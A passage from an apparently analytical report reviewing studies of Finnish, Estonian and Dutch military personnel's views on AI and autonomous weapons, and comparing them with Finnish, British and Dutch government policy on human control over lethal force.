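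A study with three kinds of human control, two outcomes, and track records either stated as equal or left out would need twelve versions. It would need about 100 soldiers per version, or 1,200 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations between any two versions. Having each soldier judge several stories would reduce that number but make the study's purpose more obvious. Either design would need the cooperation of a defence ministry, which could also draw a random sample instead of relying on colleagues to forward an email.

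The survey should also ask separately whether the operator, the commander and the manufacturer are to blame, instead of asking whether the drone is, and should let respondents answer that nobody is. Some respondents should read a scenario without autonomy, for instance one in which jamming cuts the link, the drone turns back and the vehicle reaches the convoy.

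## What Finnish and Estonian military personnel accept

Military personnel in the Finnish and Estonian studies answered general questions about military AI and unmanned vehicles, not questions about a particular attack. In both countries, they wanted a person to keep the decision to use lethal force. Otherwise, the Finnish officers were more willing to use AI than the Estonians, but they answered different questions at a later date.

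### The Finnish questionnaire

The General Staff Officer Course prepares experienced Finnish officers for senior posts. Turunen and Keinonen (2026) surveyed its students in 2023 and 2025 for *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*. The 134 respondents, 69 per cent of those invited, came from every branch of the Defence Forces and from the Border Guard.

The response rate was good, so the answers probably represent the course well, but they don't represent the conscripts and reservists who would do most of the fighting. Keinonen is a lieutenant colonel who teaches at the Finnish National Defence University, so the officers were answering someone from their own profession.

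The officers rated six statements from 1 (fully disagree) to 5 (fully agree), and about 68 per cent of them added comments. They had to assume that there was no legal obstacle to what each statement described and that other NATO members had approved something similar. They probably accepted more under these assumptions than they would have otherwise.

Turunen and Keinonen describe the comments by theme, using words such as "many" and "several", so readers can tell which reasons recurred but not how many officers gave each one.

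### Orders, maps and cyber attacks

The boldest statement was that advanced AI could "independently manage precisely defined and limited military operations" and give soldiers orders while doing so. Many respondents objected that AI must not make decisions for people, especially decisions about human lives, lethal force or legal liability. Several added that a human should always be responsible for lethal force, for reasons of ethics and criminal law.

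Others made an exception for situations that leave practically no alternative to a certain order, where they thought AI could give that order as well as a person could. Some suggested that AI could give orders to autonomous systems but not to humans. This would spare soldiers from obeying a machine, but it could also let one machine direct another machine's attack. Turunen and Keinonen don't report whether the officers who suggested it had armed systems in mind.

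Another statement concerned the common operational picture, the shared map on which headquarters follow friendly and enemy forces. Many officers would rely on an AI-generated map if the system had passed enough tests, proved reliable in practice and worked in a way they could understand. Some thought such a map would contain fewer mistakes than one made by a single person, but many still wanted a person to interpret the AI-generated map.

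Accepting such a map affects human control even if a person approves every attack. If the software wrongly marks a column of vehicles as hostile, a commander who relies on the map may approve an attack on the vehicles without noticing the mistake.

The officers mostly opposed restricting AI to routine data collection and monitoring. Several said such a limit would deliberately weaken Finland's performance. They wanted to set limits case by case, based on how reliable, secure and usable each system is. They would also use AI for some combat-related tasks, as long as people remained responsible.

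The officers considered whether to refrain from cyber operations whose consequences "are not precisely known". Some replied that nobody knows the exact consequences of artillery fire either. They thought the existing routine of identifying the target, estimating collateral damage and assessing the risk was enough. Some saw cyber attacks as a less violent option to try before physical force, but thought the effects on bystanders and infrastructure still had to be checked. They would take more risks if the survival of the state was at stake than in an offensive operation.

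The artillery comparison doesn't fit autonomous weapons well. Gunners know what they are aiming at but are unsure exactly where the shell will land, whereas a commander who uses a drone that searches for vehicles may not know what it will attack.

### In the loop or on the loop

Turunen and Keinonen conclude that the officers strongly support AI for demanding military tasks if a "human-on-the-loop" remains involved. That term usually allows a weapon to attack without waiting for approval. But the officers' comments, as they describe them, seem closer to a human in the loop, with AI supporting decisions and people always making the final one.

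The survey can't show which of the two the officers wanted, because none of its statements mentions a weapon that selects or attacks a target. An officer who lets AI plan an operation may still insist on approving each attack.

The two researchers themselves argue that the decision remains with a human because a commander will in any case decide whether to use an AI-operated weapon. This resembles the Dutch argument for control in advance, but it lacks the limits on area, time and target that make the Dutch version plausible. By this reasoning, launching any autonomous weapon would count as human control, however little the commander knew about what it would do.

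### Whether opinion changed between 2023 and 2025

Turunen and Keinonen report one change, a significant shift in autumn 2025 in answers to the statement about restricting AI to routine tasks. Most respondents then favoured using AI as widely as possible. In the comments, respondents explained that restrictions would only give the adversary the advantage.

The two cohorts are weak evidence that Finnish officers changed their minds. They consisted of different people, and the article combines their answers without giving separate numbers or a significance test. In the article, "significant" seems to mean only that the change looked large.

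If each cohort supplied 67 answers and opinion was close to evenly split, the share agreeing with a statement would have to differ between cohorts by roughly 17 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. With six unrelated statements, there would be about a one in four chance of at least one gap that large even if opinion hadn't changed.

The comments shifted in the same direction as the ratings, so the 2025 class was probably more enthusiastic. But the war in Ukraine is only one possible reason. AI tools also improved a great deal in those two years, and officers who had used them at work may have found them more useful. The change also concerned AI in general, and an officer can want AI in every headquarters without wanting drones to choose their own targets.

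For *Näkemyksiä Naton uusista teknologioista, laaja-alaisista taidoista ja niiden oppimismenetelmistä*, Mononen and Pulkka surveyed 48 students on the same course in April and May 2024 about how useful various technologies would be to the Finnish forces by 2030. Two thirds gave autonomous systems and robots one of the top two ratings, compared with 81 per cent for AI. The survey didn't cover whether such systems should attack by themselves. Mononen and Pulkka also interviewed seven researchers and professors from military schools, who thought military applications still needed a human as part of the process.

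### Estonian officers and ground robots

Estonian research has concentrated on unmanned ground vehicles, robots that drive over land and may carry supplies, sensors or weapons. In 2019 and 2020, an Estonian infantry platoon in Mali used one made by the Estonian company Milrem Robotics (Saremat, 2021, *Tehnoloogia kasutamise kavatsust mõjutavate faktorite analüüs*).

In 2020, Saremat invited all 702 officers and cadets in the land forces, the defence headquarters and the military academy to take part in a survey on their willingness to use ground robots, and 344 answered. Of the factors measured, the best predictor of willingness was whether respondents thought the robots would be useful. Older respondents were also more willing, as were those who found the robots easy to use or tended to trust technology.

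The final measure of willingness covered reconnaissance, firepower and manoeuvre, not just carrying supplies. But a soldier can operate a robot's gun by remote control, and the survey didn't ask who or what should decide to shoot. One statement was about whether using the robots could endanger human life, but Saremat had to drop it from the analysis because the answers didn't fit with the other measures of risk. Perhaps this was because respondents disagreed about whether it meant the operator's life, a comrade's or an enemy's.

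### Pekarev's eighteen interviews

The most detailed Estonian evidence comes from *Military AI and autonomous weapon systems* (Pekarev, 2024), a doctoral dissertation in sociology at the University of Tartu. Pekarev is a major in the Estonian Defence Forces and has worked there as a legal adviser. He and colleagues from the military academy collected the material for iMUGS, a European project to develop unmanned ground vehicles.

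The dissertation draws on individual interviews and on focus groups with 53 members of the public, so only the interviews are evidence about military personnel. Pekarev published the interview study separately as *Attitudes of military personnel towards unmanned ground vehicles (UGV)* (2023).

The researchers interviewed 18 people between July and September 2021, usually for about an hour. Fourteen were officers, ranging from second lieutenant to lieutenant general, two were non-commissioned officers and two were civil servants. Eight were somewhat familiar with operating a ground robot, while the other ten lacked a thorough understanding of robotics and AI. The interviewers deliberately left "AI" and "autonomy" undefined and encouraged people to treat them as synonyms. This kept the conversation open, but interviewees could have been judging quite different machines.

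Pekarev found that most of them were sceptical, especially the senior officers, and that those with hands-on experience were more optimistic. Saremat found that older officers were more willing to use ground robots. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because an officer can welcome a robot and still not want it to act by itself. Eighteen interviews are also too few to establish how views vary with rank.

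The clearest example of a task the interviewees would hand over to a robot was securing a position, which some thought it might do better than soldiers. But they didn't believe that anyone could turn the decision to use minimal force into simple rules. The two are hard to separate in practice. A robot guarding a position may detect a stranger approaching in the dark, and a person or the robot must then choose between a warning and a shot. The interviewees seem to have been willing to let a robot keep watch, but not to let it make that choice.

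They also thought machines would be easier to command in some ways, because machines feel no fear and need no motivation. But they considered the will to fight essential in war and didn't think programmers could put it into an algorithm.

Nearly all of the personnel doubted that AI could tell combatants from civilians, particularly in towns, where fighters may hide among the population. Even face paint might defeat face recognition. Some replied that soldiers also make mistakes when tired or under stress, and that a machine might notice something a person would miss.

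They also worried about cases where a machine identifies a military target but soldiers in the same place don't, or the other way round. The commander would have to decide which report to believe. Requiring a person to approve each attack gives that person the final say but doesn't help them tell which report is right.

The Estonian interviewees thought autonomous systems might need more people, including technicians and legal advisers, whereas some Dutch officers expected them to save manpower. A larger command post would work more slowly and be easier for the enemy to find. Estonia also relies heavily on reservists, who would struggle to keep up with changing technology. The interviewees preferred to spend the money on conventional equipment first.

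The Finnish and Estonian personnel wanted human control over autonomous weapons, with people keeping the final decision over life and death. They held the commander who orders the use of such a weapon responsible for the result, not the weapon's manufacturer or programmer.

These two views can lead to different rules. If responsibility rests on the order to use the weapon, a commander could set limits, launch it and answer for whatever followed. If a person must make the final decision about each death, setting limits before launch isn't enough, because the commander doesn't know whom the weapon will attack. Pekarev's findings don't show which rule the interviewees would have chosen.

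They agreed even less about regulation. Some supported a complete ban on autonomous weapons, while others wanted development to continue step by step under strict rules.

### The focus groups and the claim that soldiers and civilians agree

Pekarev held the six focus groups by video call in spring 2021, four in Estonian and two in Russian. Participants watched a short film of an armed ground robot attacking a target and then discussed it for about two hours. He concludes that the participants shared the military interviewees' main concerns. Both opposed leaving life-and-death decisions to machines, and both placed responsibility on the commander.

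The agreement may be real, but the method made it likely that the studies would find it. Pekarev took his main themes for both studies from the same review of academic literature, and he helped write both sets of questions. He then used software to map which words people used together. Such a map shows that people talked about decisions and responsibility, which the questions had asked about. It doesn't show whether they agreed, because people who disagree can use the same words.

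The focus groups were also more divided than the dissertation suggests. *Dilemmas of representation in a study of autonomous weapon systems* (Pekarev, 2023) reports that when asked who should defend Estonia, 22 people preferred machines and 9 preferred soldiers. When asked which they would rather have on the enemy side, 17 chose soldiers, 16 chose machines, and 20 had no preference. The dissertation presents this second result as a preference for facing human soldiers and bases a paradox on it, but those with a preference were almost evenly split.

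Seven people said developing these weapons was ethical, 7 said it wasn't and 13 thought it could be either, while 26 took no position. Summarizing these answers as a consensus hides how many people were undecided. The same could be true of the 18 military interviews, for which the dissertation gives no such counts.

### Whether closeness to Russia makes officers more permissive

Finnish officers argued that Finland has to keep up with technology and that Russia already uses AI and cyber weapons. Turunen and Keinonen call it obvious that a small nation "cannot afford moral superiority" if this gives the adversary a significant advantage. Their conclusion is stronger than what the officers wrote, since many officers insisted on human responsibility even when told to assume that the law and NATO allies posed no obstacle.

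The existing studies can't show whether living next to Russia affects such views, because none compares officers' answers to the same questions in several countries at about the same time. Showing whether the war in Ukraine changed these views would require answers to the same questions from before and after February 2022, which the studies also lack.

| Study | Respondents | Date | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
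| Verdiesen's Dutch experiment | 149 soldiers and 90 civilian staff | By August 2017 | A drone attack that kills children |
| Saremat | 344 Estonian officers and cadets | 2020 | Willingness to use ground robots |
| Pekarev | 18 Estonian officers, non-commissioned officers and civil servants | Summer 2021 | Ground robots and autonomy |
| Turunen and Keinonen | 134 Finnish officers | 2023 and 2025 | AI in military operations, and cyber warfare |
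| Schipper's Dutch interviews | 11 specialists and commanders | Spring 2025 | Oversight of autonomous weapons |

The Estonian personnel all answered before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the Finnish personnel all answered after it. The greater enthusiasm in Finland could therefore reflect the war, progress in AI, differences in the questions asked, or a difference between the two armies. A border with Russia can't explain it alone, since Estonia has one too.

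Military personnel far from Russia's border also make the argument about keeping up with an enemy. Some of Schipper's Dutch interviewees made it, and Turunen and Keinonen note that American officers gave the same reason for developing military AI and autonomous weapons. Sharing a border with Russia may make the argument feel more urgent.

Some Finnish officers took the war in Ukraine as proof that conventional force and the conquest of territory still matter most. But Pekarev thinks that by 2024 the war had convinced people that drones with AI are part of conventional warfare. He had no new interviews to test whether his participants had become more favourable.

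A nearby threat could even make officers more cautious. An army that may have to fight at short notice has little time to discover that an expensive system fails in the field. That could be one reason Estonian interviewees preferred conventional equipment, although they were interviewed before the invasion and may have changed their views since.

### What the Finnish, Estonian and Swedish governments want

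In a submission to the UN Secretary-General on 16 May 2024, Finland's government called it vital that "humans retain the decision on the use of force" (Finland, 2024). It supported an international agreement, either legally or politically binding, and wanted countries that develop and use autonomous weapons to take part.

Finland favours a two-tier approach that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The ban would cover weapons that operate without any human involvement and outside a responsible chain of command. Finland's examples are systems that set their own objectives, or that change or carry out their mission when no human has validated the original programme or mission framework.

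Other autonomous weapons would need a specific, limited mission with set targets, a set area and a time limit. A person would have to approve any substantial change, and the weapon's behaviour would have to be foreseeable. In a footnote, Finland adds that meaningful human involvement "does not always require constant human-machine connection", as long as the weapon's compliance with the law of armed conflict is otherwise certain.

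The commander exercises this control in advance. Losing contact with a drone after launch would be acceptable, provided that the drone could reliably obey the law within the limits set for it. If it found no targets before its time ran out, it would have to stop, because it couldn't extend the search by itself and nobody could approve an extension with the radio link down.

Finnish policy is that people should decide on the use of force and that users should be able to understand or predict the systems they use. The surveyed officers want the same. Finland also wants to regulate how forces use a technology rather than the technology itself. Similarly, the officers preferred case-by-case limits to a general restriction on AI.

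Officers who wanted people always to have the last word may disagree with the government about when the human decision has to happen. They might object to a drone that attacks after losing contact, which the government's formula could permit, or they might regard the commander's limits as the last word. Asking them about such a drone would have shown which they meant.

Sweden's position is harder to compare with its cadets' views. Like Finland, Sweden joined the 42 states that called for urgent action in September 2025, which Creutz describes as a call to start negotiations on the two-tier approach. Sweden's support for that call fits the cadets' view that an attack becomes less defensible as the weapon becomes more autonomous. But a government can support two-tier rules and still accept control in advance, as Finland does, so we can't tell from Sweden's signature how much autonomy it would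 allow.

Estonia didn't join the declaration, but it also wasn't one of the five states that voted against a resolution on autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly's First Committee in November 2025. Both facts are consistent with almost any position on human control, so they don't show that the Estonian government is more permissive than the officers Pekarev's team interviewed. Those officers disagreed about whether to ban or regulate autonomous weapons.

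## British personnel and the policy of the Ministry of Defence

None of the main studies of European military personnel covers the British forces. British officers have talked about autonomous weapons in Parliament, at a conference and to a newspaper, but their remarks don't establish how common their views are. Most of the speakers are very senior, have left the forces, or both. The Ministry of Defence has published far more on the subject than its officers have said, so British policy is easier to establish than soldiers' opinions of it.

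The UK Ministry of Defence consulted more than 100 experts over 18 months on the ethical principles in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), its policy statement on military AI. Frontline personnel took part in the interviews and workshops. The consultation also sought out critics of defence, according to *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022), by CDEI, the government's data ethics centre. But the policy statement doesn't report the frontline personnel's answers separately, and the principles apply to all military AI, including office software.

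An ethics panel also advised on the principles. It included Roly Walker, a serving lieutenant general; Richard Moyes of Article 36; and Merel Ekelhof, who attended in a personal capacity. The panel had no part in the policy on lethal autonomous weapons, the subject on which Moyes and Ekelhof had published most.

### What officers and former officers have said

The House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee held an inquiry into AI in weapon systems in 2023. Serving officers seldom speak only for themselves at such inquiries. Lieutenant General Tom Copinger-Symes gave evidence in September alongside a defence minister and a senior ministry official, according to the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), and an officer appearing with them is there to explain government policy. General Sir Chris Deverell, a former head of Joint Forces Command who no longer represented the ministry,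 had given evidence in June with an Oxford law researcher.

Lord Houghton, a retired officer and former chief of the defence staff, sat on the committee and gave some personal opinions when the Lords debated its report (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate*, 2024). He called some of the expert witnesses "technical doom-mongers" and complained that others had made an enormous ethical puzzle out of "a practical problem of battlefield management".

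Houghton's remark is close to Ekelhof's view that control lies in the ordinary work of planning and commanding attacks. But deciding how many civilian deaths a target justifies is both a practical part of managing a battle and an ethical problem. Calling it practical doesn't show that a machine can make that decision, or that a commander can make it before launch.

At the AI UK conference in March 2025, Rupert Jones, a retired army major general, described war as a race to make better and faster decisions than the enemy, and thought AI's greatest potential lay in helping commanders do that, according to Computer Weekly's *Military AI caught in tension between speed and control*. He wanted the forces to use AI for office work first, build up confidence there, and only then move on to autonomous weapons.

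Jones was also talking about office efficiency, not weapons, when he said that AI "takes humans out of the loop" and frees up money. He and the industry speakers stressed meaningful human oversight of weapons. He accepted autonomous weapons as a later step but did not specify whether a person should approve each attack.

Keith Dear went much further at the same event. Dear, a former Royal Air Force officer who advised the ministry and now works for the technology company Fujitsu, had also appeared before the Lords committee as an industry witness, according to Drone Wars' *The arms race towards autonomous weapons*. He argued that an AI system could be given the same legal tests as a soldier, on whether it identifies the target and whether the attack is necessary, proportionate and humane. If the system does better than people, he thinks it becomes unethical not to give it the authority.

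Unlike most of the Dutch interviewees, Dear says what evidence would settle the matter for him, but the test would be hard to score. Examiners can check whether a vehicle was really a tank, but experienced officers may disagree about whether three civilian deaths were excessive for destroying it. A high score on proportionality would therefore mean that the machine agrees with whoever wrote the answers.

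Dear also argues that people are too slow. Computers do most stock trading for that reason, and he expects the same in war, with one AI supervising another and people involved only "before the loop". He called insisting on a person in the loop "a choice to lose". This argument undercuts his condition that the machine must first outperform people. If war speeds up before any machine meets that condition, the argument still implies that Britain should hand over the decision.

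The political theorist Elke Schwarz, who was on the same panel, agreed that speed and control conflict but drew the opposite conclusion. She thinks the systems aren't good enough for lethal use, and that people tend to trust a machine most when they have the least time to overrule it.

### The British Army's "safety catch"

The British Army published its approach to robotics in 2022, in a version marked as a draft. Brigadier Matthew Cansdale, then head of future force development, wrote the foreword. The document sets out what the army's headquarters intends and does not record soldiers' opinions.

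The army promised varying degrees of autonomy, "but never at the expense of meaningful human control". Commanders would remain "wholly accountable" for what the machines do, and military systems would always keep a "safety catch".

It also expected human control to loosen over time. Soldiers would first control machines directly, as tools. Later they would give the machines tasks and, as trust grew, cede more control to AI that needed less supervision. Finally, the machines would outperform people and need only supervision "to retain meaningful human control". The timetable up to 2035 starts with autonomous resupply and reconnaissance and moves on to robotic firepower.

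Under this plan, the army would still call it meaningful human control when a soldier only watches. Whether that is justified depends on what the soldier can see and how long they have to react. Tom Watts, an academic who has studied air defence weapons with a colleague, told the Lords inquiry that operators have sometimes lost track of what is happening as their role changed from controlling a system to supervising it. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, he blames the speed of the systems, the complexity of their tasks and the demands on the people supervising them.

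The army wanted trust to be "optimised rather than simply maximised", because operators who trust a system too much come to depend on something they may not understand. A mock-up of a battlefield display in the same document shows how easily that could happen. One target is labelled "25% collateral damage" and "engagement authorised", but a soldier reading the display couldn't tell what the 25 per cent refers to or who authorised the engagement.

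### From "always under control" to context-appropriate human involvement

In 2017 the ministry promised that British weapons would "always be under control as an absolute guarantee of human oversight", according to The Verge Today's *UK government killer robots drones weapons*. Mark Lancaster, then armed forces minister, said it was right that "real people" operate the weapons.

British ships carried the Phalanx, a close-in gun with an automatic mode, so the promise never meant that a person approved every shot. Watts points out that the 2017 doctrine classed the gun as "automated". It fell outside the ministry's narrow definition of "autonomous", so it was compatible with the promise.

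The ministry has since withdrawn that doctrine. Its 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets". This involvement can be real-time supervision or, in advance, "control exercised through the setting of a system's operational parameters". The ministry decides case by case which form is appropriate.

"Involvement" is a weaker word than "control", since a soldier who loads a drone onto its launcher is also involved. The Ministry of Defence's more recent rules, *JSP 936 Part 1*, address this by basing policy on meaningful human control "exercised through context-appropriate human involvement". The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional debate, dates these rules to November 2024. Involvement is now a means of achieving human control, so involvement that gives nobody any control shouldn't be enough.

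In its rules, the ministry accepts that some ideas for weapons may be impossible to deliver safely and ethically, but presumes it is "much more likely" that staff can make any given idea work by following the procedures. It takes the same view in its 2022 policy, where it compares AI to electricity: nobody planning a major system begins by asking whether electricity would make it irresponsible, because engineers solve the safety problems along the way. The comparison doesn't suit target recognition very well. A motor that passes its factory tests will work much the same way in a foreign city, but recognition software may not, and an enemy will be trying to fool it.

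### What the formula permits

The ministry gives the example of a ship under attack by hypersonic missiles, where the defences may have to open fire faster than a person could react. Few participants in the European studies would object to that. But the 2022 policy doesn't restrict control exercised in advance to defensive weapons or to attacks on objects. A drone that searches for vehicles to attack over land for an hour without a radio link could also meet the requirement, if the ministry judged that a commander had set suitable limits.

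Ukraine's Saker Scout drone uses computer vision to find and strike 47 preset categories of military equipment, as well as infantry, according to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*. Choosing some of those categories is one way to set operational parameters. The formula doesn't make clear whether that would be enough for a British commander, or for how large an area or how long a flight.

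Other parts of the policy are somewhat more specific. Nobody may use an AI system without clear lines of responsibility, and the person designated as responsible shouldn't accept that responsibility unless "satisfied that they can exercise control commensurate with the various risks". Personnel must also understand a system well enough for their role, which may include knowing when not to use it.

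The power to refuse responsibility is probably the strongest safeguard in the document, because it gives a particular person a reason to ask awkward questions. But it depends on that person getting good answers. The Dutch officer with a veto over the Hawija airstrike had a similar power but couldn't check the intelligence.

Ministers often say that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and doesn't intend to develop any, though it already has some under the standard definition. In a 2024 submission to the United Nations, quoted by the Financial Times, the government defined fully autonomous weapons as those "that operate without context-appropriate human involvement" or outside human responsibility. The ministry decides which involvement is appropriate, so the assurance amounts to a promise not to build weapons that the ministry itself considers unacceptable.

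The ministry's wording about aircraft has been less consistent. In air doctrine updated in November 2022, it said that Britain had no "armed autonomous aircraft systems" and did not intend to develop them. Watts already thought this needed clarifying, because the forces had ordered Switchblade 300 drones, whose operators approve each strike but whose manufacturer claimed that full autonomy was almost possible. *The Defence Investment Plan* (UK Ministry of Defence, June 2026) includes £220 million for "advanced armed autonomous drones" to fly alongside Apache helicopters. The ministry's intention may have changed, or it may now be using "autonomous" in a second sense, to mean that the drones fly themselves and not that they choose their own targets.

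### The objection that it could mean almost anything

In Article 36's *New UK Government position on “autonomous weapons”*, British members of the Stop Killer Robots coalition welcomed that the government had dropped its 2017 definition and recognised that some weapons are unacceptable. But they argued that context-appropriate human involvement "could mean almost anything", and that the military was telling the public to leave the matter to it.

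The Ministry of Defence's policy doesn't require limits on how long an autonomous weapon operates or over what area. It doesn't require users to understand the target profile, the pattern of sensor readings that triggers an attack. It also gives no indication of whether a machine may automatically fire at people.

The criticism holds for control exercised in advance, though "almost anything" is a slight exaggeration, given the duty on whoever accepts responsibility. One commander might restrict a drone to attacking tanks on a short stretch of front line, while another might let it attack any military vehicle in a province for a day. Both have set operational parameters, and the policy gives no way to tell which of them has enough control.

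A witness told the Lords inquiry that the government's term might be helpful, but that the work of establishing what it means "has yet to be done", according to a UK Parliament transcript. Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2022) records that a peer asked the ministry in September 2022 how it would develop the concept to give officers operational guidance on which weapons and practices were acceptable.

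Jurriaan van Diggelen, a civilian researcher at the Dutch institute TNO, offered one possible answer in the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). He described control in advance as a contract in which a person works out what could happen and instructs the machine accordingly. He said the machine should never make a moral decision that the person hasn't planned for, and forces shouldn't use a machine that its users find very unpredictable. This would make the British formula more specific, because a commander who couldn't foresee how a drone would act over a whole province would not have enough control to launch it.

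### The government's reply

The Lords committee urged the government to proceed with caution. According to Computer Weekly's summary, the government replied that caution was already part of its whole approach. The Ministry of Defence's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* also cites the government's discussions with technologists, ethicists, lawyers and civil society. Forces News reported that James Cartlidge, then the minister for defence procurement, gave the standard answer when a fellow Conservative MP raised the subject in the Commons.

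The ministry's best defence is its argument in the 2022 policy that military uses of AI vary too much for uniform rules, and that limits imposed early would be arbitrary and soon out of date. This is a fair objection to a single maximum flight time for every autonomous weapon, but it doesn't answer the campaigners, who only wanted the policy to address duration and area. Finland's government addresses both without fixing any numbers, by requiring each mission to have set targets, a set area and a time limit. Britain could adopt the same wording and still let commanders choose the limits for each mission.

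The ministry may prefer general wording because that leaves it free to buy weapons that nobody has designed yet. Watts found the American requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" similarly vague, calling it ambiguous and possibly elastic.

### Carns on taking the human out of the loop

At the end of May 2026, the Financial Times reported that ministers were re-examining whether people must always choose the targets of lethal weapons, and that some officials wanted human involvement to become optional. The newspaper had interviewed Al Carns, the armed forces minister, after a drone industry summit in Riga. Carns is a former Royal Marine, but he was speaking as a politician. He was also fairly new to the job, since he was still minister for veterans in September 2025 (Parallel Parliament, *Use of Drones in Defence Debate*, 2025).

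Carns told the paper that he always says there must be a human in the loop, but that Britain needs "the ability to take the human out of the loop when required" because its adversaries won't care about having one. He said some British missiles already fly ahead, identify targets and strike them. He insisted that his views fitted current policy and that Britain would keep to its strict rules on autonomous weapons.

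Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) relayed the story two days later and quoted the line about adversaries, but it left out the sentence before it, in which Carns supported a human in the loop. The idea that human involvement should be "optional" comes from the original newspaper's account of unnamed officials, not from Carns.

Whether Carns stayed within policy depends on what he meant, and he gave no example that would make this clear. Policy already allows a weapon to attack without anyone approving the attack or being able to stop it, if suitable limits set beforehand give a person control. If he meant that, he was right, and the newspaper was wrong to describe British policy as requiring people to choose every target. If he meant that a commander could also do without those limits, he was proposing something the policy forbids.

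His reason was not new. Westminster Brief's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* reports that an MP, in a question to Luke Pollard, armed forces minister in June 2025, quoted the government's strategic defence review as saying that Britain's competitors were likely to ignore common ethical standards. Pollard answered that compliance with humanitarian law was "absolutely essential". A senior British military official, whom the Financial Times doesn't name, made a similar point about adversaries in a London lecture in December 2025, and said that machines were "already hunting humans" in Ukraine. The newspaper takes him to be in favour of reopening the debate too, but someone who warns about the enemy's weapons may want better defences against them rather than the same weapons.

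An accident earlier in May 2026 shows why the limits matter. Two Ukrainian drones aimed at a Russian oil facility hit one in Latvia instead. Ukraine's government blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials said one theory in the Latvian military was that jamming had disrupted the drones and they had locked on to the wrong facility by themselves. A limit on the area where a drone may attack does not work if jamming prevents the drone from determining its location.

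The policy may soon change. In February 2026, the government began reviewing how it regulates uncrewed and autonomous military systems, which it said must suit "the current era of threat". In the investment plan published in June, the ministry promised a new overall approach to AI and new frameworks for its responsible use. The plan also funds AI-enabled swarms.

### Existing law and a new treaty

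Britain holds that the existing law of armed conflict applies in full to autonomous weapons. Ministry lawyers review every new weapon, and using one that can't satisfy distinction, necessity, humanity and proportionality would break the law.

In an annex to the 2022 policy, the ministry goes much further. It opposes weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle", and states that their use "could not satisfy" the basic principles of humanitarian law. The ministry therefore treats human involvement as an existing legal requirement, not just a policy that ministers can revise. If the officials in the Financial Times report want to make involvement optional, they would have to explain why weapons the ministry considered unlawful in 2022 are now lawful.

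Outside lawyers are less certain that the law contains such a rule. The Financial Times, citing international law experts, reported that no British commitment explicitly bans removing people from targeting decisions. One of the experts, Jessica Dorsey of Utrecht University, warned that removing them could put heavy pressure on the rules about responsibility, foreseeability and the protection of civilians. On that view, if the government dropped the formula, it would have more difficulty showing that any particular attack was lawful.

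Instead of a treaty, the government preferred in 2022 to build "norms of use" and to agree on the characteristics that make it impossible for a weapon to comply with existing law. It wanted the UN expert group to remain the main forum, but the British campaigners objected that Britain had refused to support a mandate for negotiating a new protocol there. In its 2024 submission the government said that no state should develop or deploy fully autonomous weapons, but each state could use its own idea of appropriate involvement, so this was not clear support for a ban. In *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the UK Ministry of Defence still aimed to "advance norms" on how existing law applies, and Britain was not among the 42 states that called for urgent action that September.

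A practical argument for Britain's reluctance is that rules would be hard to enforce. Van Diggelen told the Lords that it would be very difficult to prove an enemy had used a weapon in fully autonomous mode because, unlike a chemical weapon, it leaves no traces. Gopal Ramchurn, a computer scientist at Southampton, doubted that anyone could police rules on who builds military AI. But van Diggelen also thought regulation could be effective. And it would be just as hard to check compliance with the norms Britain favours, or with existing law whenever that law depends on what a person decided before the launch.

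### Where policy, law and officers differ

| Question | Ministry policy | Law | Officers, former officers and Carns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a person approve each attack? | No | No explicit rule | Carns: normally, but not always. Dear: no |
| Must someone be able to stop an attack? | Not always; suitable limits can be enough | Attackers must cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that it is unlawful | British Army: there must always be a "safety catch" |
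| Who is responsible? | People, from developers to users | States, and individuals who commit crimes | British Army: commanders, "wholly" |
| Are new international rules needed? | Norms for applying existing law | No treaty specific to these weapons | Jones and other panellists: global limits on "uncontrollable" systems |

In the second row, the army appears to contradict the ministry, but whether it does depends on what it meant by a safety catch. If it meant that someone can always stop an attack, the army promised more than ministry policy requires and more than Carns would accept. If it meant something like the catch on a rifle, which prevents firing but can't stop a bullet that has been fired, a drone that stays locked until a commander releases it would qualify, even if nobody could stop it afterwards. It is similarly unclear what the legal duty to cancel an attack requires once a drone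 has lost contact, because its commander may never learn that a bus has driven up to the target.

The difference over responsibility is harder to explain away. The ministry's principles allow responsibility to extend beyond the unit using a weapon to other parts of the ministry and to the companies that built it. The army assigns all of it to commanders, as the Estonian interviewees did. A British commander could therefore be solely responsible for a recognition error in software that somebody else chose, tested and updated. That would be a good reason for the commander to want tighter limits on the weapon than the ministry requires.

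## Dutch, German and French policy compared with what their personnel say

Of the three countries, only the Netherlands allows a real comparison between policy and what personnel say. Its ministers have explained their position at length, and Schipper interviewed people who write the army's rules or would have to follow them. The German evidence consists of a general's remark from 2018 and a researcher's opinion about soldiers. France officially draws a clear distinction between the weapons it rejects and those it accepts, but none of the main studies asked French officers about it.

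### The Dutch definition of 2015

The Advisory Council on International Affairs and the Advisory Committee on Issues of Public International Law advise the Dutch government on this subject. In 2015 they defined an autonomous weapon much more narrowly than the standard view does. In the wording Schipper quotes, the weapon attacks "targets matching certain predefined criteria", and people deploy it "on the understanding" that nobody can stop an attack once it has begun.

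The second condition excludes weapons with a human on the loop. It probably excludes a ship's gun, because the crew can switch it off. It also excludes a drone that searches for vehicles to attack, as long as its operator expects to be able to call off an attack.

Read literally, the definition depends on what people expected when they deployed the weapon. Suppose two commanders launch identical drones, and jamming cuts both radio links, so nobody can control either drone. Under the definition, only a commander who expected to lose contact has used an autonomous weapon.

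Because the first condition requires predefined criteria, the definition excludes a machine that works out for itself what kinds of thing to attack, which is the machine that worries people most. The advisers can't have meant to approve of it. They were describing weapons that an army might plausibly use, and Schipper observes that they built human control into the definition by requiring people to set the criteria.

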